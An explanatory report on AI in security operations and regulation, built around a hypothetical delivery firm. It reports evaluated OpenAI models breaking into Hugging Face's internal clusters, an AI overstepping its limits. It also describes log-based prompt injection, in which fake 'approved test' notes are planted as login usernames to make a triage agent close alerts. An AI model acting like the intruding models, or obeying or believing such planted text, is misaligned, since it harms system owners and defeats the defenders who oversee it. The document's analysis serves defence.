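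Self-review made the agents less accurate. The agent that reviewed its own answer corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The agent that used checking questions corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. In most of its reversals, the first of these agents had retrieved nothing new and was only reinterpreting what it had already read. Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it, but the agents ran about as many searches before closing as before escalating, and four of the five found fewer records before closing.

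Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these errors. One model, the Strategist, gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another, the Adversary, sees the evidence and the verdict but not the reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge decides, and may close an alert only on positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. In one case the Strategist judged with 95% confidence that seven logins to one mail account within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary found no failed logins and no logins from outside, which is consistent with a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

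With the same GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. The team also removed roles one at a time and tested the results on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks:

| Roles | Escalated alerts that were attacks | Attacks escalated | Tokens per alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategist alone | 90.9% | 92.6% | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 85.0% | 94.4% | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 92.9% | 96.3% | 15,383 |
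| All three | 98.0% | 92.6% | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system, at less than a fifth of the cost. The debate between the roles mainly removed false alarms. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing an alert that the Strategist would have escalated. The low miss rate therefore probably comes from how the Strategist searches, since it is instructed to record an empty result as a gap. AIDA ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

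If AIDA did equally well on the delivery firm's alerts, it would forward about 19 of the 20 real ones and 12 of the 1,000 false ones. One analyst could check those 31 in about five hours, and the model would cost around $111 a day.

The firm should not count on that, because the main test was easy in one respect. Two detection rules for bad web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts, and AIDA missed seven. Nobody could have written that program without knowing the answers, since bad web requests are often harmless on a live site. But the test is weak evidence of how AIDA handles alerts that look alike and differ only in context. AIDA's designers also adjusted its instructions using other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording,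 with a different attack, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. That result is more reassuring, though 20 alerts is a small sample.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used investigations from real security teams. Its system sends each alert to specialised agents, for example one for impossible travel between two logins, and escalates the alert if any of them finds cause. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 78%, compared with 66% for a single agent using the same tools, and its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9%. The median alert took about two and a half minutes, compared with 45 seconds for the single agent. The paper's definition of its false-positive rate is hard to follow. If it means the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates, the delivery firm would still have 142 false alerts a day, or about 24 hours of checking.

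### Hunting without an alert

A triage agent starts from an alert, so it cannot help with an intrusion that the detector missed. Threat hunting means searching the logs without an alert. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) tested five models on databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records with attacks hidden in them. The models wrote their own database queries and had to flag the exact time of every malicious event. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of these events on average.

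All three researchers work for Simbian, which sells AI agents for threat hunting and other security work, and Kumar is its founder and chief executive. Simbian gains if customers believe that a language model alone is not enough, which doesn't make the result wrong but is a reason to look at how the team scored the models. To pass, a model had to find at least half the malicious events for every attack tactic, such as stealing credentials or moving to another machine. Opus 4.6 did this for 5 of 13 tactics while finding 3.8% of events overall, which is possible only if a few tactics account for most of the events. The Indian Express reports that in a later round with 11 models, Opus 4.6 saw an average of 159 malicious events per run and flagged 113 of them. An analyst who received 113 correct flags would know that there was an intruder, even with thousands of events missing from the list.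 The tactics that the models missed almost entirely are more worrying.

MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports a score of 46% for Opus 4.6 in that later round, apparently because the figure counts attack tactics rather than single events. The newer Opus 4.7 did not beat Opus 4.6, and no model passed.

Models have improved since then, and *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newer ones on a related task in September. An agent received three leads, one of them from a real attack, and searched logs in which fewer than 0.07% of records came from the attacker. With complete logs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra collected enough evidence to prove 80.3% of the attacker's provable actions, compared with 16.4% from running only the searches that the leads prescribed. The task is easier than Simbian's because the agent has a place to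 start, and a program generated the logs, so 80.3% and 3.8% are not directly comparable. But it would be a mistake to treat 3.8% as the limit of what models can do in December 2026.

Across 11 models and seven sets of logs, the agents collected enough evidence to support 44.3% of provable actions on average, but cited enough of it in their reports to support only 25.0%. The agents also adapted poorly to missing logs. In one run, an agent without network logs queried a missing web log and never found evidence that was still available elsewhere. The delivery firm would need to test an agent on the logs the firm keeps.

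Judging how far an attack has gone is difficult even with the evidence laid out. If a web log records a request for the server's list of user accounts and a normal response, this shows only that the request arrived. The system log is needed to show that the command ran, and the network log to show that the list was sent out of the network. In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models such evidence from several logs, already matched up, and asked whether it showed preparation, execution, a result or too little to tell. The best model was right 44.44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An analyst who gets a wrong answer may shut down a server over a harmless probe, or treat a completed theft as an attempt.

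### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, published *Security incident disclosure*, an account of an intrusion into its own systems. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset and took over a machine that processes uploads by using two features of the company's software that could run code contained in a dataset. It then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was a group of OpenAI models under evaluation. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president Brockman called the incident a watershed moment for cybersecurity.

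The company's anomaly detector passes its signals to a language model, which tries to separate real ones from the daily noise. A combination of signals exposed the break-in, but the intruder had already reached internal clusters. The company then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some of the delay was in getting the alert to a person, which a better model would not have sped up.

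The staff then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. No second team did the work by hand for comparison, but reading 17,000 entries at ten seconds each would take one person 47 hours before any analysis began.

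Hugging Face first tried commercial models. The work required submitting many real attack commands, which the providers' safety filters blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials listed in the log to an outside provider.

The filters therefore blocked the victim's investigation but did not stop the intruder. Hugging Face advises choosing a capable model that runs in-house and having it vetted and ready before an incident. It does not conclude that providers should remove the filters. The delivery firm would have to rent or buy suitable computers and try the model on old logs, which costs money even in years without an incident. It would also have to trust an open-weight model that might contain a backdoor. Agreements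 that give vetted defenders access to less restricted commercial models could spare smaller firms some of this expense and risk, if they sign up before an incident.

### Finding flaws for a few pounds each

Hugging Face closed the two openings only after somebody had used them. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre tried to find such openings before anyone used them. Over a month, teams from nine government organisations used AI models to examine code that their departments had published. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. Some would have let outsiders bypass logins or run code on a server. The teams found no sign that anybody had exploited the flaws, and the departments fixed all the critical ones.

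The £32 leaves out the salaries of everyone involved, and some of the 407 were already known or blocked by other defences. The teams got the best results by giving models narrow jobs in a fixed sequence. One team used six stages, each challenging the output of the one before, and a person still checked every line of the final output. The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than this structure.

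The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using models to look for flaws in its own cloud platform. The tests ran on a separate copy with no real data and assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, one model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five separate steps, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers thought that routine review would probably have missed it. Model time for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

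Having a model review the source code produced the most "high" and "critical" reports with the least preparation, but it also took up the most staff time. Many of the reports were wrong or exaggerated, and only the most experienced engineers could sort them. Letting an agent attempt attacks took longer to set up but gave more conclusive findings, since a successful attack shows that a flaw can be exploited. The exercise also tested the institute's defences. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials.

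### The PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. If PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data, it jumps straight to its clean-up code, which treats the half-built data as complete. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that an attacker who sends the right web request can use this to run commands on the server. A related flaw left PHP using memory it had already released.

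A developer working for the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's upkeep, saw signs of the memory problem in 2024. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) explains that the developers could not agree on a repair because nobody had demonstrated an attack and the possible repairs risked breaking existing programs. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit with AI models. Twelve days later it reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day. The repair took another ten weeks.

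The developers planned to publish it on 22 October, and had given it in advance to companies that package PHP for others. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the foundation's account of how the plan failed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media, along with false details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project moves the release forward by a day |
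| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of the attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, ships a repaired version more than six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Agreed time of the official release |

Chainguard's early release helped its customers but exposed other PHP users. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one, and most PHP users had no repaired version to install yet. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that no law enforces such embargoes, so they hold only while every participant chooses to keep quiet.

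The damage seems to have been limited. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An attack is harder in practice than in a demonstration because the attacker must know the exact version and build of PHP on the server. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026), Amazon's monitoring recorded attempts even before the announcement, and Amazon does not know how those attackers had learned of the flaws.

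AI made the PHP flaws easier to repair but also more dangerous. Without the audit, the developers would probably have left the problem unfixed, because nobody knew how to exploit it. That stopped being safe once somebody could build the attack in under two weeks.

### Why checking and patching take longest

Suppose a model produces $N$ findings in the delivery firm's code. An engineer needs $c$ hours to check each one, a share $r$ of them are real, and each real one takes $f$ hours to fix, test and release. The total work is

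$$N\,(c + r f).$$

If there are 400 findings, each takes an hour to check, 20% are real and each real flaw takes ten hours to fix, the work takes 400 × (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1,200 hours, or about seven months for one engineer. A model that delivered the findings in a day instead of a month would not shorten this work. It would only lengthen the firm's list of known but unfixed flaws, which an attacker with a similar model could also find.

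Volunteer-maintained software is in a worse position, because strangers can send findings to its maintainers. Since July 2026, PHP's security team has published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT. The PHP Foundation (2026) had complained in May about careless AI-written reports that wasted maintainers' time and hid the real ones. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Well-run bug-finding programmes also add to maintainers' work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm's engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects and proposed 64 code changes in the first week of a programme with OpenAI.

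Other models can do some of the checking. At the internet company Cloudflare, according to R&D World, a separate agent running on a different model tries to disprove every finding, and another stage checks whether an outsider could reach the flaw. The second model should be different because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, which is also why self-review failed in ALERT-BENCH. If such a filter removed three quarters of the delivery firm's false findings, the total would fall from 1,200 hours to 960.

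Most of the remaining work is fixing the flaws. Models are becoming good at writing repairs, and the best one scored 80.36% in November on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs. But the PHP developers also had to decide which existing programs they were willing to break, and the delivery firm would have to test a repair to its driving software on real vans, which can't be rushed. Cloudflare's security chief warns that teams that release patches faster than they can test them create worse bugs than the ones they fix.

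A fix also has to be installed. When the PHP fix came out, nearly 73% of installations were running versions that the developers no longer supported. A firm that keeps its software up to date can install an urgent fix in minutes, so routine upgrades may do more for its security than another scan for flaws.

### Writing for the agent that reads the logs

Attackers can put their own text into logs. A web server records the URL each visitor requests, and a login page may record whatever somebody typed as a user name. An intruder could try to log in to the delivery firm's server with a user name that reads like a note from the security team, saying that tonight's activity is an approved test. The server rejects the login but records the user name. When the triage agent later searches the logs for the intruder's IP address, the results include the fake note.

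The agent may obey such text as an instruction, as in any prompt injection, or accept it as true. A model trained never to follow commands in a log can still count a false statement as evidence. AIDA's rule for closing alerts increases this risk because it requires positive evidence of harmlessness, which the attacker can supply. Keeping the Adversary and the Judge apart from the Strategist's reasoning does not help much when all three read the same planted note. In AIDA's second test, all three roles agreed to close the alert for the one attack that the system missed, because the single record they had was incomplete.

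An attacker can also mislead the agent without writing to it. They can use each address or file name only once, so a search for it finds nothing else, or bury the important records under thousands of routine ones. The Hugging Face intruder left decoy activity. Wei and colleagues name prompt injection as a weakness of CORTEX, and Tsegai and colleagues warn that attackers may influence the evidence, but neither team tested its system against text written to fool it. Both teams' miss rates therefore apply to attackers who did not know that a language model would read the logs.

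The firm can reduce the danger by labelling each log field with who could have written it. The agent could then use a user name to search but not as a reason to close an alert. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the agent access to account roles, approved maintenance and change records, which would help because only the firm's staff can write them. An ordinary program can check that every closed alert cites at least one such record, so an attacker would also have to break into a system such as the maintenance calendar.

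### What the agent may do

In AIDA, the models have to go through an ordinary program to access the logs. It checks their requests and can only run searches, so a hijacked model can reach a wrong verdict but cannot delete records or switch off a detection rule. The agent also does not need general internet access, which would be risky because logs contain passwords and keys that a planted instruction might tell it to send elsewhere.

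Closing an alert is itself a power worth limiting. The firm could let the agent escalate freely but send every alert about the update server or the signing keys to a person, whatever the agent thinks. Analysts could also recheck a random 5% of what it closes. With AIDA's figures that would be about 49 alerts a day, or eight hours' work. If an intruder's planted notes caused the agent to close ten alerts, the chance that at least one turned up in the sample would be

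$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

That is not high, but together with the escalated alerts it would occupy two analysts instead of 21.

Some firms will want the agent to respond as well, by locking accounts or disconnecting machines, because an automated intruder can attack outside office hours. But an attacker who can plant evidence could trigger the same responses. If the agent could stop any van that looked compromised, an attacker could try to make all 1,000 look compromised. The firm could let the agent lock one account or pause one van for an hour, and require a person to approve anything larger. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as a tool to support analysts, and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

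An agent that looks for flaws needs more freedom, because it has to run attacks to find out whether they work. The firm can give it a copy of the system with no customer data or working credentials, as AISI did, and let it propose repairs that an engineer must approve. The firm should also check the automation around the agent. One of the UK pilot's findings was that an outsider could post a comment on a government code repository and have part of the comment run as a program with access to the repository's secret tokens. No language model was involved; the automation copied the comment into a deployment setting, and a later step executed it.

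## What current security rules require

Until now the delivery firm has been free to choose its own precautions. If it starts selling its vans, driving software and dispatch agent to courier companies in the European Union, EU law will set some of them. Different laws cover the van and the agent. The United States and Britain have so far relied mainly on voluntary standards and promises for AI.

| Instrument | Who must comply | How they show it | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
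| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Conformity assessment, often by the maker itself | €15 million or 3% of turnover | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software | Conformity assessment, mostly by the maker itself | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
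| UN Regulation 155, as applied in the EU | Vehicle manufacturers | Audit and approval by a public authority | Loss of approval, and up to €30,000 per vehicle | New vehicle types since July 2022, all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| EN 304 223 and the UK code | Nobody | The firm's own assessment | None | Available now |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Not applicable to developers | None for developers | Since 2 June 2026 |
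| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | External auditor and board committee | None | First deadline 31 December 2026 |
| UK proposals of October 2026 | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Turnover here means worldwide annual turnover, and the limit is normally the higher of the two figures. A conformity assessment is how a maker shows that a product meets legal requirements, either by self-declaration or through an outside body.

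### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit, and AI used as a safety component in products that need an outside safety check. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must meet these requirements.

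The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a provider to design its system for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. If the system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Backups and fail-safe plans can count towards robustness, so a separate braking controller like the one described earlier would help a provider comply.

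Few laws mention attacks on machine learning as directly as Article 15, but it sets no minimum level of resistance to any of them. A provider whose sign classifier resists 60% of sticker attacks cannot tell from the text whether that is enough. A fixed threshold would not solve this, because the success rate depends so much on the attack. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would have passed almost any threshold in their original evaluations.

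Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. For most of the sensitive purposes, the provider checks its own system, writes technical documentation and signs a declaration. For a safety component, it follows the procedure in the law covering that product. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has followed harmonised standards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

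The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements because the standards and many of the national authorities were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment entered into force. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems with sensitive purposes, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

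Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to Cooley, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one unit in time can go on selling identical ones. This may discourage security fixes, because a provider that retrains its model to resist a new attack could lose the exemption if the change counts as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

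myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of Article 15. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees. If the delivery firm had 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million, it would face a fine of at most €3 million. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such rule, so the same firm could pay up to €15 million under that law.

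### Why Article 15 does not apply to the van

The AI Act sorts existing product laws into two lists. High-risk AI in products on the first list, such as toys and medical devices, has to meet Article 15 directly. The second list covers motor vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in those products, and Article 15 is not among them. The delivery firm's perception models are therefore outside the one binding EU provision that names data poisoning and adversarial inputs, although a misread stop sign is close to a textbook example of the danger.

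The AI Act indirectly affects vehicles and aviation by amending their laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under them. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* reproduces the clause for airport security equipment, and the one for automated vehicles is worded similarly. It has applied since 27 July 2026 but sets no date by which the Commission must write such rules for vehicles. The amendment also lets member states permit tests of these products in real conditions before approval, to check them against requirements that include Article 15.

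Machinery, which includes many warehouse robots, moved from the first list to the second in July 2026. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers set no such deadline for driverless vans.

The dispatch agent probably falls outside Article 15 too. The amended Act excludes AI from the definition of a safety component if it is used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency, automation or convenience. Assigning parcels to vans fits that description. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger people, which it could if the agent can send vans onto closed roads. Even then, the agent would be a safety component of a vehicle, so Article 15 would still not apply directly.

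Separate rules apply to the underlying language model. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. These measures make theft or tampering at the developer less likely, but the rules do not require anyone to test the agent that the delivery firm builds with the model.

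### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must come with secure default settings and controls against unauthorised access. The manufacturer must also keep a list of software components, test the product regularly, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

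Several of the robots described earlier would have trouble meeting these requirements. Every Go2 robot dog contained the same encryption key, and HOBOT's window cleaner installed firmware from anyone who could connect to its update service. For most products, though, the manufacturer does the assessment itself and then attaches the CE mark. An outside body has to examine only certain categories, such as firewalls, and some others if the manufacturer has not followed harmonised standards. A careless manufacturer could therefore put a non-compliant product on sale before the authorities noticed.

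From December 2027, a firm may not sell software with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and this rule will matter more as AI finds more of them. In the earlier example, a model produced 400 findings in the firm's code, of which 80 were real. Once an engineer has confirmed those 80, the firm knows about them and must fix the exploitable ones before selling the software. Avoiding the search for vulnerabilities would be risky because the firm also has a duty to test regularly.

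The reporting duty came first. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page by Ireland's cybersecurity agency (NCSC Ireland), confirms that the duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security, once it becomes aware of them. The report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the website manufacturers use to submit reports.

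If the delivery firm learned at nine on a Monday morning that thieves were exploiting a flaw in its dispatch software, it would have to send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) also lists a final report, due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

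Manufacturers do not have to report flaws that they repair before anyone exploits them, according to TechTarget. SharkNinja would probably not have had to report the flaw in its robot vacuums, since there is no public evidence that criminals used it. Manufacturers must report exploited flaws in old products, including products they no longer support, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But they do not have to search their old products for such flaws.

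Early reports give the authorities a list of weaknesses that many users have not yet patched, and attackers would like to have that list. The PHP embargo failed even though only a fairly small group knew about it. A separate European Commission legal act covers when national teams may withhold a notification from the others. Volunteer projects will face the duty later than companies, and ENISA says that open-source software stewards, the organisations that support free software used in business, will report through the platform "once applicable".

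Like Article 15, the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover the van, because it exempts products that fall under the EU's vehicle safety regulation, which has its own security rules. The Act covers the dispatch agent if the firm sells it as software that customers install. A service that runs only in the firm's cloud is generally not a product under the Act, unless a product needs it to work. While the firm used the agent only for its own deliveries, the Act did not apply, because the firm was not putting a product on the market.

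If a high-risk AI product also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, complying with that Act can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker must still show in its declaration that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so it cannot ignore data poisoning. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements apply separately.

### Approval for vehicles

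UN Regulation 155 does apply to the van. A UN forum for vehicle rules adopted it in 2020, and countries that use the UN's approval system can apply it. In the EU it has been compulsory for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not take part in this system.

The manufacturer needs two approvals. The first is a certificate for its security management, valid for at most three years. To get it, the manufacturer must show the approval authority how it identifies risks, tests its vehicles, manages its suppliers, and detects and responds to attacks on vehicles already on the road. The second approval is for each type of vehicle. The manufacturer documents its risk assessment and protections, and the authority or a testing organisation checks a sample of the protections on an actual vehicle. Under the other laws described here, manufacturers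 often assess their own compliance.

An annex to the regulation lists threats, including dishonest staff with access to the manufacturer's servers, tampered software updates, forged messages on the vehicle's internal network and false satellite positioning signals. A companion, UN Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to protect the update process, which covers much of the danger from a breached update server. The annex does not name stickers that fool a model, false lidar echoes or poisoned training data, but manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, so an authority could reasonably ask the delivery firm about all three. Whether it asks depends on how much its inspectors know about machine learning.

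ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to carry out such an assessment. Regulation 155 does not require manufacturers to use it, but many do because it gives the authority something familiar to check. The delivery firm would start with something worth protecting, such as the van's ability to stop at a junction, and describe how losing it could hurt somebody. It would rate the harm to road users, work out how an attacker could cause it, and rate how feasible each route is. The two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5. The firm would then avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example, through insurance), or accept it with a written reason.

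A sticker on a stop sign could cause severe harm, but the feasibility of such an attack is hard to rate. Most of the sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed, which suggests a low rating. But a single new attack that transfers well between models could make that rating wrong, so the firm would have to repeat the assessment as new research appears. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their assessments current.

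Another weakness of the method is that it rates harm to road users without requiring a manufacturer to consider how many vehicles one attack can reach. A tampered update and a sabotaged brake controller might both rate as severe, although the update could affect 1,000 vans. The firm can and should add the number of vans as a factor, given the earlier estimate that a server breach would cost 100 times as much a year as tampering with one van.

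The approval authority can refuse or withdraw approval, and without it the firm cannot sell the van. Under the EU's vehicle approval law, the Commission can also impose fines of up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report the results of their monitoring to the authority at least once a year, and more often if relevant. It sets no deadline for an exploited flaw in a driverless van comparable to the 24-hour warning required for the same kind of flaw in a robot vacuum.

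### EN 304 223 and the UK code

The British government published its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, then turned it into a technical specification and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The code and the standard share the same 13 principles, which cover an AI system from its design to the disposal of its data. They set different duties for developers, for the organisations that operate a system and for those that control its data.

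These documents suit the dispatch agent much better than the laws do. The UK code lists data poisoning and prompt injection among its reasons for treating AI differently from other software. Under the code, developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of those permissions. Developers should also record where their training data came from, document changes to a system's standing instructions, and have the system tested for security before release. A major update counts as a new version and needs new tests. If the delivery firm followed all of this, its agent could probably change only the order it was handling.

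ETSI EN 304 223 is voluntary. Its central provisions use the word "shall", but only to mark what a firm must do to claim compliance. A courier company could write the standard into its purchase contract with a delivery firm and sue if the firm ignored it. Following the standard would not count as compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, because ETSI did not write it as one of the Act's harmonised standards.

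### Voluntary access and audits in the United States

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs federal agencies to act but leaves companies free to decide whether to take part. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities so that several teams do not examine the same program, confirms the findings, and helps distribute patches in order of priority. This addresses the bottleneck in the PHP case, where checking and repair took far longer than discovery, although the clearinghouse could not have enforced the embargo that leaked.

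Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) also uses classified tests to decide which AI models with advanced hacking abilities count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision on a model they are still building, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the due date for the clearinghouse and 1 August for the access framework. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access.

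A developer can stay within the framework by granting one day of access, and it breaks no rule if it grants none. The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order as a basis for licensing, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

Six companies went a little further on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the four layers of control that they promised:

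- controls that monitor models in training and use, including for hacking and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The one-page Accord leaves legislation for later, suggesting only that it may make sense "over time". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

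The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promise only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date.

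These commitments mostly concern what the models might do, as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. They could make the model behind a dispatch agent less likely to break into something on its own, but they do not give the delivery firm a right to see the auditor's findings or require anyone to test how the model handles a hostile delivery note. If a signatory publicly claimed to have controls that it lacked, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deceiving customers, but it would be punishing only the false claim, not the lack of controls.

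Binding rules are more advanced in the states. Crowell & Moring mentions state laws on transparency and incident reporting, safety audits in Illinois, and new California laws that set up a way to validate AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's principles. Trump's new task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report to him, until the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches.

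### Britain's proposals

In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and extend them to more of their suppliers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announces that the government will "explore" strengthening parts of the bill to cover risks from AI, including AI systems that escape human control. The government will also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, because these incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

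The proposals, as published, do not bind AI developers. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said companies should not release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, but nothing in the announcement would stop a company from doing so. The bill mainly regulates operators of essential services, which buy AI and have little influence over how developers train it. The government says it will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators, so it could still add duties for developers.

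### What falls between the rules

For the delivery firm selling in the EU, the rules cover conventional attacks on the van fairly well and most attacks on the learned parts poorly:

| Attack | Main binding EU rule | How directly it covers the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampered update sent from the server | UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Named |
| False satellite position | UN Regulation 155 | Named |
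| Stickers on a road sign, or false lidar echoes | UN Regulation 155 | Only as another relevant risk |
| Mislabelled clips that plant a backdoor | UN Regulation 155 | Only as another relevant risk |
| Planted instructions in a delivery note | Cyber Resilience Act, if customers install the agent | Not named, and most duties start in December 2027 |
| Customers' addresses leaked by the agent | General Data Protection Regulation | Covered as a breach of personal data |

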